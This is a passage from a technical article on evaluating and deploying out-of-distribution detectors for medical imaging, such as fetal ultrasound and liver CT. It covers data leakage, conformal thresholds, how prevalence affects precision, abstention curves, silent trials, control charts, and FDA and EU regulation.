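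The mistake is common. The scoping review *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* found that only two of 44 deep-learning studies met all three of its criteria for credible results.

Leakage does not always inflate a detector's AUROC. *PathoSafe* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an OOD detector for malaria microscopes whose AUROC changed by no more than 0.002 when the researchers split the data by blood slide. They could only find this out by making that split. The safe design uses different patients for training, for setting the threshold and for the final test.

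### Unfamiliar images that nobody tuned on

Developers of a diffusion detector choose settings such as a noise level, a distance and a threshold. If they use images of abdomens to choose these settings and then test on abdomens, the result is little evidence of how well the detector will flag femurs. On one pair of image collections, choosing settings with other images from the unfamiliar collection raised the AUROC of Javid and colleagues' DUO by 22 points. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) proposed a more realistic test, in which the unfamiliar images for tuning and for testing come from different datasets. Developers of a detector for fetal heart images could tune it on heads and test it on abdomens and femurs, then swap the roles.

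Results also need to be reported separately for each kind of image, unlike the fetal heart results, which pool heads, abdomens and femurs. Changes of scanner and changes of anatomy also need separate results, as in the OpenMIBOOD benchmarks.

Testing at another site shows whether the threshold still works there. Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, tested six detectors on software already used to outline livers at a cancer centre in Houston. The detectors looked for outlines that needed major correction, which is failure detection rather than OOD detection in the strict sense. The best one compares the outlines from five versions of the segmentation network and flags a scan if they disagree too much. The researchers set its threshold on 400 patients, then tested it on 400 others and on 100 patients with scans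 from 69 mostly outside sites in seven countries. It caught every failure in both test groups, but it wrongly flagged 12% of good outlines internally and 23% externally. The AUROC, which was 0.97 internally and 1.00 externally, did not show this problem because it measures how well the scores rank the scans and does not depend on the threshold.

### Counting patients instead of frames

A confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the test data. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) studied how these intervals behave across 24 medical imaging tasks, with 19 trained models for each type of task. A classification result typically needed about 250 cases for an interval 0.1 wide, such as 0.75 to 0.85. For AUC, the interval was still wider than 0.05 with 1,000 cases.

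These figures assume independent cases. Several images from one patient are not independent, and André and colleagues warn that ignoring this generally makes the interval too narrow. He and colleagues give the standard correction, in which n images count as only

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. Here m is the average number of images per patient, and ρ is the correlation between results for images of the same patient.

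The fetal heart detector rejected 75% of 3,162 unfamiliar images. If the images were all independent, the 95% interval would run from about 73.5% to 76.5%. If they instead came from 100 fetuses, and the correlation ρ between images of the same fetus was 0.5 (both numbers are invented), they would give about as much information as 194 independent images. The interval would then run from about 69% to 81%.

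Researchers can avoid estimating ρ by using a bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the test set. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) draws whole patients with replacement, keeps every image of each patient drawn, and recalculates the AUC. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. Images from the same video also need to be resampled together. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) groups 681 colonoscopy images into 273 video sequences and resamples the sequences.

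The bootstrap fails to measure uncertainty when every resample gives the same value. Bennett and colleagues report a sensitivity of 1.00 with an interval from 1.00 to 1.00, because the detector caught all 13 internal failures and no resample could contain a missed one. An exact binomial calculation gives a lower limit of about 0.75. André and colleagues call such single-point intervals misleading.

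### A threshold from familiar images alone

A hospital can set a threshold without any unfamiliar images. It scores a calibration set of familiar images that played no part in training and picks a cut-off that few of them exceed. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe an exact version. With n calibration images and a score that is higher for more suspicious images, the p-value of a new image x is

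p(x) = (1 + number of calibration images that score at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

The detector rejects an image x if p(x) ≤ α, where α is the share of familiar images the hospital is willing to reject by mistake. With 99 calibration images and α = 5%, it rejects an image if no more than four calibration images score as high or higher.

If the new image is familiar, it is equally likely to hold any rank by score among the 100 images, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top five. This is true however good or bad the diffusion model is. For a false-alarm rate of α, the calibration set needs at least 1/α − 1 images, which is 19 for a 5% rate and 99 for a 1% rate.

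The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have collected, but a hospital has only one. With 99 calibration images, the true false-rejection rate will usually lie between 2% and 10%. With 999, it will usually lie between 3.7% and 6.4%. Bates and colleagues also offer a stricter version that holds for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, though the detector may catch fewer outliers.

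Related images weaken the guarantee here as well. He and colleagues calculated an upper limit on their malaria classifier's error rate for degraded images, using about 3,600 cells from about 30 slides. When they treated the cells as independent, the limit was 5.4%, but it held in only 40 of 200 random re-splits of the slides. Treating each slide as one observation raised the limit to 25.2%, which held in all 200. They found the problem less severe for their OOD threshold. For ultrasound video, a simple precaution is to calibrate on one randomly chosen frame per patient.

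The calibration images must also resemble the images the detector will receive, so the 5% rate may no longer apply if the scanner changes.

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only familiar images. A detector that gave every image a random score would also meet the 5% target, but it would catch only 5% of unfamiliar images. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) also distinguishes false exclusion, which calibration controls, from false inclusion, which it does not. In its simulations, a 5% target produced false-exclusion rates of 4.9% to 5.2%. The fetal heart detector rejects 20% of heart views at its published threshold. A hospital could use calibration to lower that to 5%, but the detector would then catch fewer than 75% of the other images, and Mishra and colleagues' results do not show how many fewer.

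One threshold may also be too strict for one heart view and too lenient for another. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) compares a single threshold with a separate one for each familiar class, setting them to accept at least 95% of familiar samples. It then picks the exact percentage by limiting the share of missed anomalies on a validation set, which requires examples of anomalies.

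Bennett and colleagues also used known failures to set their threshold, choosing the value that maximised sensitivity plus specificity on their first 400 patients, 52 of whom had failed outlines. They point out that finding failures by hand is slow, especially when the software rarely fails, and that the hospital may have to repeat the work whenever the software changes.

### How prevalence changes precision

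In the fetal heart test, 73% of the rejected images were unfamiliar, but so were 42% of all the images tested. If unfamiliar images make up a share π of all images, then

precision = π · sensitivity / (π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · (1 − specificity))

The table shows what would happen to 1,000 images for several values of π if the sensitivity stayed at 75% and the specificity at 80%.

| Share of images that are OOD | OOD images rejected | Heart views rejected | Precision | OOD share of accepted images |
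|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% (test set) | 319 | 116 | 73% | 19% |
| 20% | 151 | 161 | 48% | 7% |
| 5% | 38 | 191 | 16% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 8 | 199 | 4% | 0.3% |

If 5% of images were unfamiliar, five in six rejected images would be ordinary heart views. The 5% is an assumption that might suit software that receives images a sonographer has already selected as heart views. If the detector ran on a whole scan, which covers 13 anatomies, most frames might be unfamiliar and the precision could exceed 73%.

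Specificity matters most when unfamiliar images are rare. To reach 50% precision at 5% prevalence with the same sensitivity, the detector would need a specificity of about 96%.

Prevalence can change which detector is preferable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated pictures, calculates precision when 1% of pictures are synthetic. One detector would reach 57%, but an ensemble of detectors would reach only 13% because it had 9.4 times as many false alarms. The study advises users to derive thresholds from their own base rate.

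Prevalence was low in Bennett and colleagues' liver study, where only 13 of the 400 internal test patients had failed outlines. The best detector's F1-score of 0.36 and sensitivity of 1.00 imply a precision of about 22%, so it flagged about 59 scans to find the 13 failures. That may still be worthwhile, since staff would check 59 outlines instead of 400.

### Deciding when to abstain

An accuracy-coverage curve measures how well a detector prevents wrong answers. Coverage is the share of images for which the system gives an answer, and the curve shows the diagnostic model's accuracy on those images as the detector's threshold becomes stricter.

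Suppose a classifier receives ten images, five from a familiar scanner and five from a new one, and misclassifies one from each. Detector A ranks all five images from the new scanner as more suspicious than the rest, so its AUROC for OOD detection is 100%. Detector B mixes the two groups and has an AUROC of 56%, but it ranks the two misclassified images as the first and third most suspicious.

| Coverage | Accuracy with detector A | Accuracy with detector B |
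|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 75% | 88% |
| 60% | 83% | 100% |
| 40% | 75% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% |

Detector A mostly discards correct answers, because the classifier works well on images from the new scanner. Detector B is much better for deciding when to abstain, even though it barely distinguishes between the scanners.

Wong and colleagues found this conflict in real fetal ultrasound. Their training set, SONAI, has 8,963 images of the abdomen, brain, femur and thorax planes. They combined each of four classifiers (for plane, scanner, file type and body mass index group) with eight ways of estimating uncertainty. Two use the spread of the class probabilities, two use an extra output that predicts errors, two use the density of training images in feature space, and two use repeated predictions from altered versions of the network. They trained each combination from five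 random starts, which gave 160 models.

The other two datasets were BCNatal, from another site with similar scanners, and an African dataset from less advanced scanners. SONAI and BCNatal also include images of other planes, which were used as examples of unfamiliar anatomy. The table shows which classifier gave the best detectors in each test.

| Test | Best classifier for the detector |
|---|---|
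| Detecting the same planes from BCNatal | Scanner |
| Detecting the same planes from the African dataset | Scanner |
| Detecting other planes from SONAI | Plane, by far |
| Detecting other planes from BCNatal | Scanner, slightly ahead of plane |
| Abstaining on BCNatal or African images | Plane |

Wong and colleagues note that some of the BCNatal images of other planes came from different probes or protocols. The scanner classifier would detect those differences, so its lead on these images probably has little to do with anatomy.

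For the abstention test, Wong and colleagues used each detector to decide when the plane classifier should answer, and measured the area under the accuracy-coverage curve. Detectors built on the scanner classifier generally gave a lower area than those built on the plane classifier. They suggest that the classifier does not necessarily fail on a different dataset. They recommend judging a detector by OOD performance if it is used to warn that incoming data have changed, and by abstention performance if it is used to decide which cases go to a clinician.

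The abstention test included only the four planes that the classifier was trained to recognise. It therefore shows that a detector can be good at flagging images from unfamiliar scanners and still predict the classifier's errors poorly, but it does not show whether the same is true of a detector that is good at flagging unfamiliar anatomy.

Mishra and colleagues report no accuracy-coverage curve for the fetal heart detector, but we can roughly estimate one point from their figures. If we again assume that 5% of images are unfamiliar, the view classifier alone would be right on 88% of the heart views and wrong on every unfamiliar image, for an overall accuracy of about 84%. The detector would reject 23% of all images. If it rejected correctly and incorrectly labelled hearts at the same rate, accuracy on the remaining images would be about 87%, a small gain for so many rejections. If the rejected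 hearts included all the mislabelled ones, accuracy would be about 98%. The detector's value at this prevalence therefore depends mostly on which hearts it rejects.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) explains that the area under the curve favours models that are already accurate when they answer everything, so it partly measures the classifier instead of the detector. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different summary, the average risk of an undetected failure. This counts errors as a share of all cases, including those the system declined to answer. In the example with ten images, the system using detector A at 40% coverage answers four and gets one wrong, so 25% of its answers are wrong but 10% of all cases are undetected errors.

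### Corruptions, held-out classes and real outliers

Synthetic corruptions are the easiest test material to make. Researchers can blur or recolour an in-distribution image by a chosen amount, so they know what has changed. The original label still applies, so they can also check whether the diagnostic model has begun to fail. But artificial damage may not resemble the problems a clinic encounters.

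Leaving some classes out of training gives real test images with unfamiliar content, which can come from the same scanners as the familiar ones. But which classes are left out largely determines how hard the test is.

Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava (2024), in *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?*, used both hard and easy test cases on tissue images. They expected held-out muscle to be hard to distinguish from stroma, which is also fibrous, and fat to be easy. They criticise earlier work for using images that were too easy, such as prostate tissue against breast lymph nodes.

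They treated the corrupted images differently from the held-out classes. They argue that a robust model should tolerate some blur, so a detector should flag only the corrupted images that the model gets wrong. They scored this with the prediction rejection ratio, which is near 100% if low confidence reliably indicates errors and 0% if it is unrelated to them.

The two tests can favour different methods. With one pretrained network on colorectal tissue, ViM had an AUROC of 88.6% on held-out classes, against 80.9% for the highest class probability. On corrupted images, the highest class probability had the better rejection ratio, at 61.7% against 53.2% for ViM. Wong and colleagues also found that a method can be good at one task and mediocre at the other.

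Real clinical outliers are the most relevant test material but the hardest to collect and interpret. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* tests a diffusion model on one such outlier, vascular stents. The model turns an ordinary CT scan of the abdominal aorta into one that looks as if the patient had received contrast dye. It was trained on scans from 244 patients in Oxford, none of whom had a stent. The external test set has 5,950 slices from 61 patients at hospitals in Poland, Britain, Greece, Brazil and Belgium. Of these, 1,575 slices from 18 patients contain a stent.

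The researchers measured uncertainty, because reconstruction error can't be used in the usual way when the output is meant to differ from the input. Most of their six methods generate 400 versions of each slice, for example from different starting noise, and calculate how much each pixel varies. The average or maximum of this variation over the image is used as an OOD score.

Five of the six methods separated slices with stents from slices without them with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85. The sixth method analyses only the network's last layer, and its AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.82 depending on how the researchers combined the pixels. A detector based on distances to training images in feature space reached 0.43 to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Generating the 400 versions took over 40 seconds per test case.

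This is a more realistic test than a synthetic implant would be, but the stent slices come from only 18 patients. If each patient counted as one observation, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a 95% interval of roughly 13 points either side, so the differences between the five better methods may well be due to chance. Differences between hospitals could also have made stents easier or harder to detect, and the study doesn't report results by hospital.

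The researchers also excluded patients whose two scans aligned poorly or whose aorta the software could not outline acceptably. These exclusions were necessary for checking the synthetic images against real ones, but they may have removed some of the most unusual scans, which a detector in a clinic would also receive.

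## From laboratory results to clinical use

A laboratory test shows how well a detector separates one collection of images from another. Before a hospital relies on a detector, the hospital or the manufacturer also has to support four claims about the clinic:

- The detector catches the images on which the diagnostic model fails.
- Staff can afford to deal with the familiar images that it rejects.
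- It works at other sites and keeps working over time.
- Staff act correctly when it flags an image.

There is hardly any direct evidence for these claims from diffusion-based detectors. Brief searches of PubMed and a preprint archive in late 2026 found no prospective studies, which test a detector on new patients as they arrive, and no silent-mode studies, in which a detector runs on live data but nobody in the clinic sees its output. Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of detector.

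### One image through the workflow

Suppose heart-imaging software saves a frame from a fetal scan, but the frame is of the abdomen. The table shows what could happen to that frame in a plausible installation.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | The software reads the file header and confirms that this is an obstetric ultrasound image | The header is wrong, or it is right but doesn't give the view |
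| Reconstruction | The diffusion model turns the abdomen into a heart | The model copies the abdomen |
| Score | The comparison registers the change | The distance measure misses it |
| Rejection or release | The score crosses the threshold, and the software withholds the heart label | The threshold suits a different scanner |
| Human review | The sonographer recognises the abdomen and finds a better frame | The sonographer dismisses the flag out of habit |
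| Record | The system stores the frame, reconstruction, score, software version and decision | The system stores only rejected frames, so nobody can look for misses |

The sonographer gets a heart label and no warning whether the model copied its input, the distance measure was poor or the threshold was bad. An engineer needs the stored reconstruction and score to tell which of these caused the error, so the record should include at least a sample of the accepted frames.

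The input check takes little effort and can remove many scans. For their liver study, Bennett and colleagues started with 17,911 CT scans from 919 patients. They kept scans whose descriptions specified the liver, and removed those that were non-axial, non-diagnostic or showed only part of the organ. This left 1,890 scans from 892 patients, so the detectors never received many of the plainly unsuitable inputs.

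Headers can be wrong, however. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) warn that mislabelled examinations can lead a hospital to apply a model to the wrong kind of study. Some of them work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. In the fetal example, the header is correct for every frame of the scan, so checking it cannot identify unsuitable frames and the detector must find them all.

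### Live scanning and offline reading

At 30 frames per second, live software must process each frame within 33 milliseconds. Even the path score, which takes 55 milliseconds per image, would be too slow. A detector that took one second would lag by 30 frames, and a fetal heart beats two or three times in that second.

The software could instead check only the frames that the sonographer freezes or saves, where a delay of a second matters little. Flags would then need to arrive before the appointment ends, while the sonographer can still take another picture. If a flag arrives late, the software may already have shown a wrong label, and the sonographer may have moved on.

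Offline reading allows more time for detection. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* describes a prospective study in which a server received X-rays as soon as they were acquired, drafted a report within seconds and logged all activity to a monitoring database. A detector on such a server could take a minute without delaying a radiologist who opens the case an hour later. But by then the patient may have gone home, and replacing a rejected image could mean another visit. A flagged case can also go unread if nobody is responsible for it.

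Fast inference doesn't guarantee that a clinic gets results quickly. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of software for Alzheimer's disease, distinguishes inference in under a minute on one graphics card from end-to-end turnaround. Turnaround also includes data transfer, preprocessing, failed quality checks and clinician review.

Radiotherapy planning is a good candidate for a slower detector. According to *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies*, clinics are bringing AI into synthetic image generation, organ outlining and treatment planning. An unsuitable scan at the start could therefore affect several later steps, and a check that takes minutes is a minor delay by comparison.

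In either setting, someone has to decide what happens when the detector crashes or times out. For heart views, withholding the label is safer, since the sonographer can label the frame by hand.

### Catching the diagnostic model's failures

The best evidence that a detector catches failures would be a record of the diagnostic model's mistakes on consecutive patients and the detector's decision for each mistake. Bennett and colleagues come close to providing this, although their study was retrospective and did not test a diffusion model.

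Their best detector caught every failure, but two common baselines in OOD research did much worse. The highest class probability caught 7 of the 13 internal failures and 2 of the 5 external ones. An energy score, calculated from the network's raw outputs, caught 4 internal failures and no external ones. A method's popularity in OOD research is therefore a poor guide to its value in this clinic.

The most common failure was an outline that missed part of an enlarged left lobe. Others involved cysts, metastases or a distended stomach. A liver clinic would expect to see such patients, so a detector designed to reject scans of the wrong organ would probably accept theirs.

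The failure rate also depends on the definition of failure. One radiologist judged that 10% of the internal outlines and 12% of the external ones needed major correction, but by majority vote of three readers, the figures were 3% and 5%. Researchers should define failure before anyone looks at the detector's scores.

Evidence is also weak in synthetic CT generation, where the generated image is the intended output. *Cone-beam CT-based synthetic CT generation for adaptive radiotherapy* reviews software that turns the CT scans taken during a course of radiotherapy into images suitable for calculating dose. It finds limited evidence that uncertainty or OOD measures can identify cases with clinically relevant errors.

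### Running a detector silently

A silent trial could test much of this without affecting patients. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one in the British National Health Service, in which an AI system analysed chest X-rays but radiologists and clinicians could not see its output. The researchers later reviewed the results and used them to configure the system and prepare its safety documentation. The system looked for abnormalities rather than OOD images, but the trial design would suit an OOD detector just as well.

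Experts would later label the flagged images and a random sample of the accepted ones. The sample is needed to estimate how many unfamiliar images the detector missed. If the experts found no unfamiliar images in a sample of 1,000, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of unfamiliar images among all accepted images would be about 0.3%.

Rare inputs may not appear during the trial. If one image in 10,000 shows the wrong organ, a trial with 5,000 images has a 61% chance of containing none. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* therefore calls for documented stress tests before live use, for example with severe metal artefacts and anatomy outside the training distribution.

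The trial would also measure how much work the detector creates. In a CT test by Zamzmi and colleagues, the detector wrongly flagged about 15% of ordinary slices, which would mean about 15 false alarms a day for a department that scans 100 ordinary slices daily. The 15% comes from a reported specificity of 84.8%. The paper also gives 88.4%, but the lower figure fits its confidence interval better.

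A system at a hospital in Eindhoven produced far fewer alerts. In *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025) logged the organ outlines drawn by AI and those used clinically. They detected 93 outliers in six months, or about four a week, which a department could probably review. However, this system checks outlines after the AI has drawn them, so its alert rate doesn't show how many alerts an input detector would raise.

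### Moving to another hospital

Zamzmi and colleagues also tested their detector on chest X-rays. They set its limits using images from the US National Institutes of Health, and it flagged 85% of the images from a hospital in Spain.

They present this as a success because the detector picked up a subtle change in the source of the data. But if the Spanish hospital used it to screen images, it would reject most of them, including ordinary chest X-rays.

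A buyer also needs to know what "external validation" means in a manufacturer's report. In the review of synthetic CT, the strongest label is "locked external validation", which applies only when an unchanged model is tested on patients from an independent centre. If the developers first fine-tune the model on data from the new site, the test is an "external adapted evaluation". A hospital that plans to adjust the detector locally should look for adapted evaluations too, since the detector may not be usable without the adjustment.

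### Control charts and single images

Performance can also change at a hospital where the detector worked well at first. A control chart, a standard tool for noticing this, plots a summary statistic over time with limits that mark its normal range (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*). A value outside the limits triggers an alarm. The designer tries to keep the false alarm rate below a chosen level while detecting important changes quickly.

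The image threshold checks each image separately, while the chart tracks the daily average score. Suppose a hospital receives 100 independent images a day, and one is an abdomen that scores 10 standard deviations above normal. The threshold rejects it immediately. But the abdomen raises the day's average by only 0.1 standard deviations, about as much as the average normally varies from day to day, so the chart will probably show nothing.

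If a new scanner raises every score by 0.3 standard deviations, a threshold three standard deviations above the original mean will reject 0.35% of images instead of 0.13%, assuming normally distributed scores. But the daily average will rise by three times its ordinary variation, so a chart of that average is likely to trigger an alarm soon.

Rejected images and chart alarms also call for different responses. A rejected image goes to a person, who decides about one patient. Feng and colleagues say that after a chart alarm, the hospital should look for the root cause and decide whether to correct anything. This requires the model's developer, healthcare providers, IT staff and statisticians to work together.

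A simple chart judges each day separately. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations, so it can detect a modest change that lasts. For a score that rises when images look unfamiliar, the running total is

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − k)

where xᵢ is the average score on day i, μ is its normal value and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. A matching total watches for falls. Common settings are k = σ/2 and h = 4σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the plotted value.

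If the daily average rises by one σ and stays there, a simple chart with limits at three σ takes 44 days on average to raise an alarm. The CUSUM total grows by about half a σ a day, so the CUSUM chart raises an alarm after about eight days. But it also raises more false alarms, about one every 168 days when nothing has changed, compared with one every 370 days for the simple chart. These figures assume that daily averages are independent and normally distributed.

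### Drift in simulations and in one hospital

Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. A neural network turned each image into features, and the score was their cosine similarity to the average features of the familiar images. In the first month, up to 1% of each day's images were unfamiliar. The share then rose slightly:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images in the second month | CUSUM result |
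|---|---|---|
| Axial CT slices | 3–5% slices in other planes | Alarm two days after the change |
| Chest X-rays | 2–4% other medical images | Alarm on the first day |
| Adult chest X-rays | 3–5% children's chest X-rays | Rapid alarm, but false alarms before the change |

In the CT simulation, the simple chart raised an alarm on day 34 and then stayed mostly within its limits. This comparison may understate how well the chart can perform, because the paper's wording suggests that the limits for daily averages came from the spread of individual images. An average of 100 independent images varies only a tenth as much, so those limits would be far too wide.

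Using its limits for single images, the detector also flagged roughly 15% of CT slices. Limits at three standard deviations would flag only about 0.3% of familiar images if scores were normally distributed. One likely reason for the difference is that cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, which can skew the scores. Another is that the limits came from the network's own training images, which it may fit more closely than new ones.

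A control chart can track any score, including one from a diffusion model, but it cannot compensate for a poor score. When Zamzmi and colleagues used features from an autoencoder, the detector flagged only 1.4% of the non-axial CT slices.

The researchers acknowledge that real drift may be more complex than their simulations, and that an alarm doesn't identify the cause. When children's X-rays trigger an alarm, for instance, the cause could equally be a change of site or imaging technique rather than the patients' age. The researchers also didn't test what a hospital should do after an alarm, such as retraining the model.

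During six months of routine care, the Eindhoven system detected 16 shifts and one gradual drift in addition to the 93 outliers. Van Acht and colleagues used Nelson rules, which flag patterns such as a long run of values on the same side of the average. The shifts and drift amount to roughly one alarm every 11 days, and someone would have to investigate each one.

### How staff respond to a flag

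A silent trial cannot show whether staff respond correctly to the flags, because they never see them. The Alzheimer's review recommends testing this by comparing clinicians who work with and without the AI. Relevant outcomes include changed decisions, review time, additional investigations and errors with clinical consequences.

For a heart detector, researchers could insert known abdomen frames into recorded scans and count how often sonographers accept the heart label, with and without a flag. They would also need to count how often staff discard a good heart view because the detector flagged it. The searches found no such study of OOD detectors in imaging. *CHILD* (2026) makes human involvement part of the detection method, but researchers would still need to test in the clinic how staff respond to its flags when they are busy.

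At low prevalence most flags are false, and frequent false alarms may lead staff to dismiss flags. Staff can also make the opposite mistake of treating an accepted image as verified. The review of Alzheimer's software also calls for a predefined pathway for unusable scans and uncertain outputs, which requires naming the person who reviews a flag and setting a deadline for the review.

### Rules and recommendations in the United States

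The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final, nonbinding guidance on planning updates to AI software in advance. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that such a plan lets a manufacturer make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one. Some changes still need a new submission.

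A diffusion detector may need a new threshold or more training when scanners change. The manufacturer could describe these updates in advance, along with how it would test them.

The FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled devices is still a draft. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), it covers the content of marketing submissions and the design, development, deployment and maintenance of these devices. The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which holds lower-priority topics.

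The binding duties are more general and do not mention OOD detection. Manufacturers must obtain authorisation where their type of device requires it, run a quality system and report serious incidents. In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain published ten principles of good machine learning practice, which call for monitoring deployed models and mention dataset drift but not OOD detection. An international forum of device regulators issued its own version in 2025, and both versions are recommendations.

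### Binding law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main requirements for medical devices do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. A model on the market by then can stay on sale without meeting them unless its design changes significantly.

*Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that AI-enabled devices count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, except for the narrow group that manufacturers can certify themselves. High-risk systems must be accurate and robust, log events automatically and allow human oversight, and their providers must monitor them after sale. The Act does not name OOD detection, but a detector could help a manufacturer meet several of these duties.

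The detector might also count as a safety component in its own right, because the amended definition includes a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A detector sold to prevent wrong diagnoses seems to fit, but one sold only to save staff time may not.

Manufacturers still have little technical detail to work from. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management. A manufacturer that follows such standards is presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

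The EU's medical device regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, but it does not name out-of-distribution detection. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the regulation and change how the AI Act applies to devices. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes the central change as moving the device rules from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex.

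Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to products in Section B, and those on robustness, logging and human oversight are not among them. Lawmakers rejected moving medical devices to Section B when they amended the Act in 2026, but the Commission's proposal kept the issue open. In September, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) reported that the TÜV association, which represents German testing organisations, had warned against taking medical devices out of the AI Act in this way.

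The European Parliament will vote on the device reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). If the final law includes the move, any specific duty to make medical AI robust to unsuitable images would have to come from the device rules.
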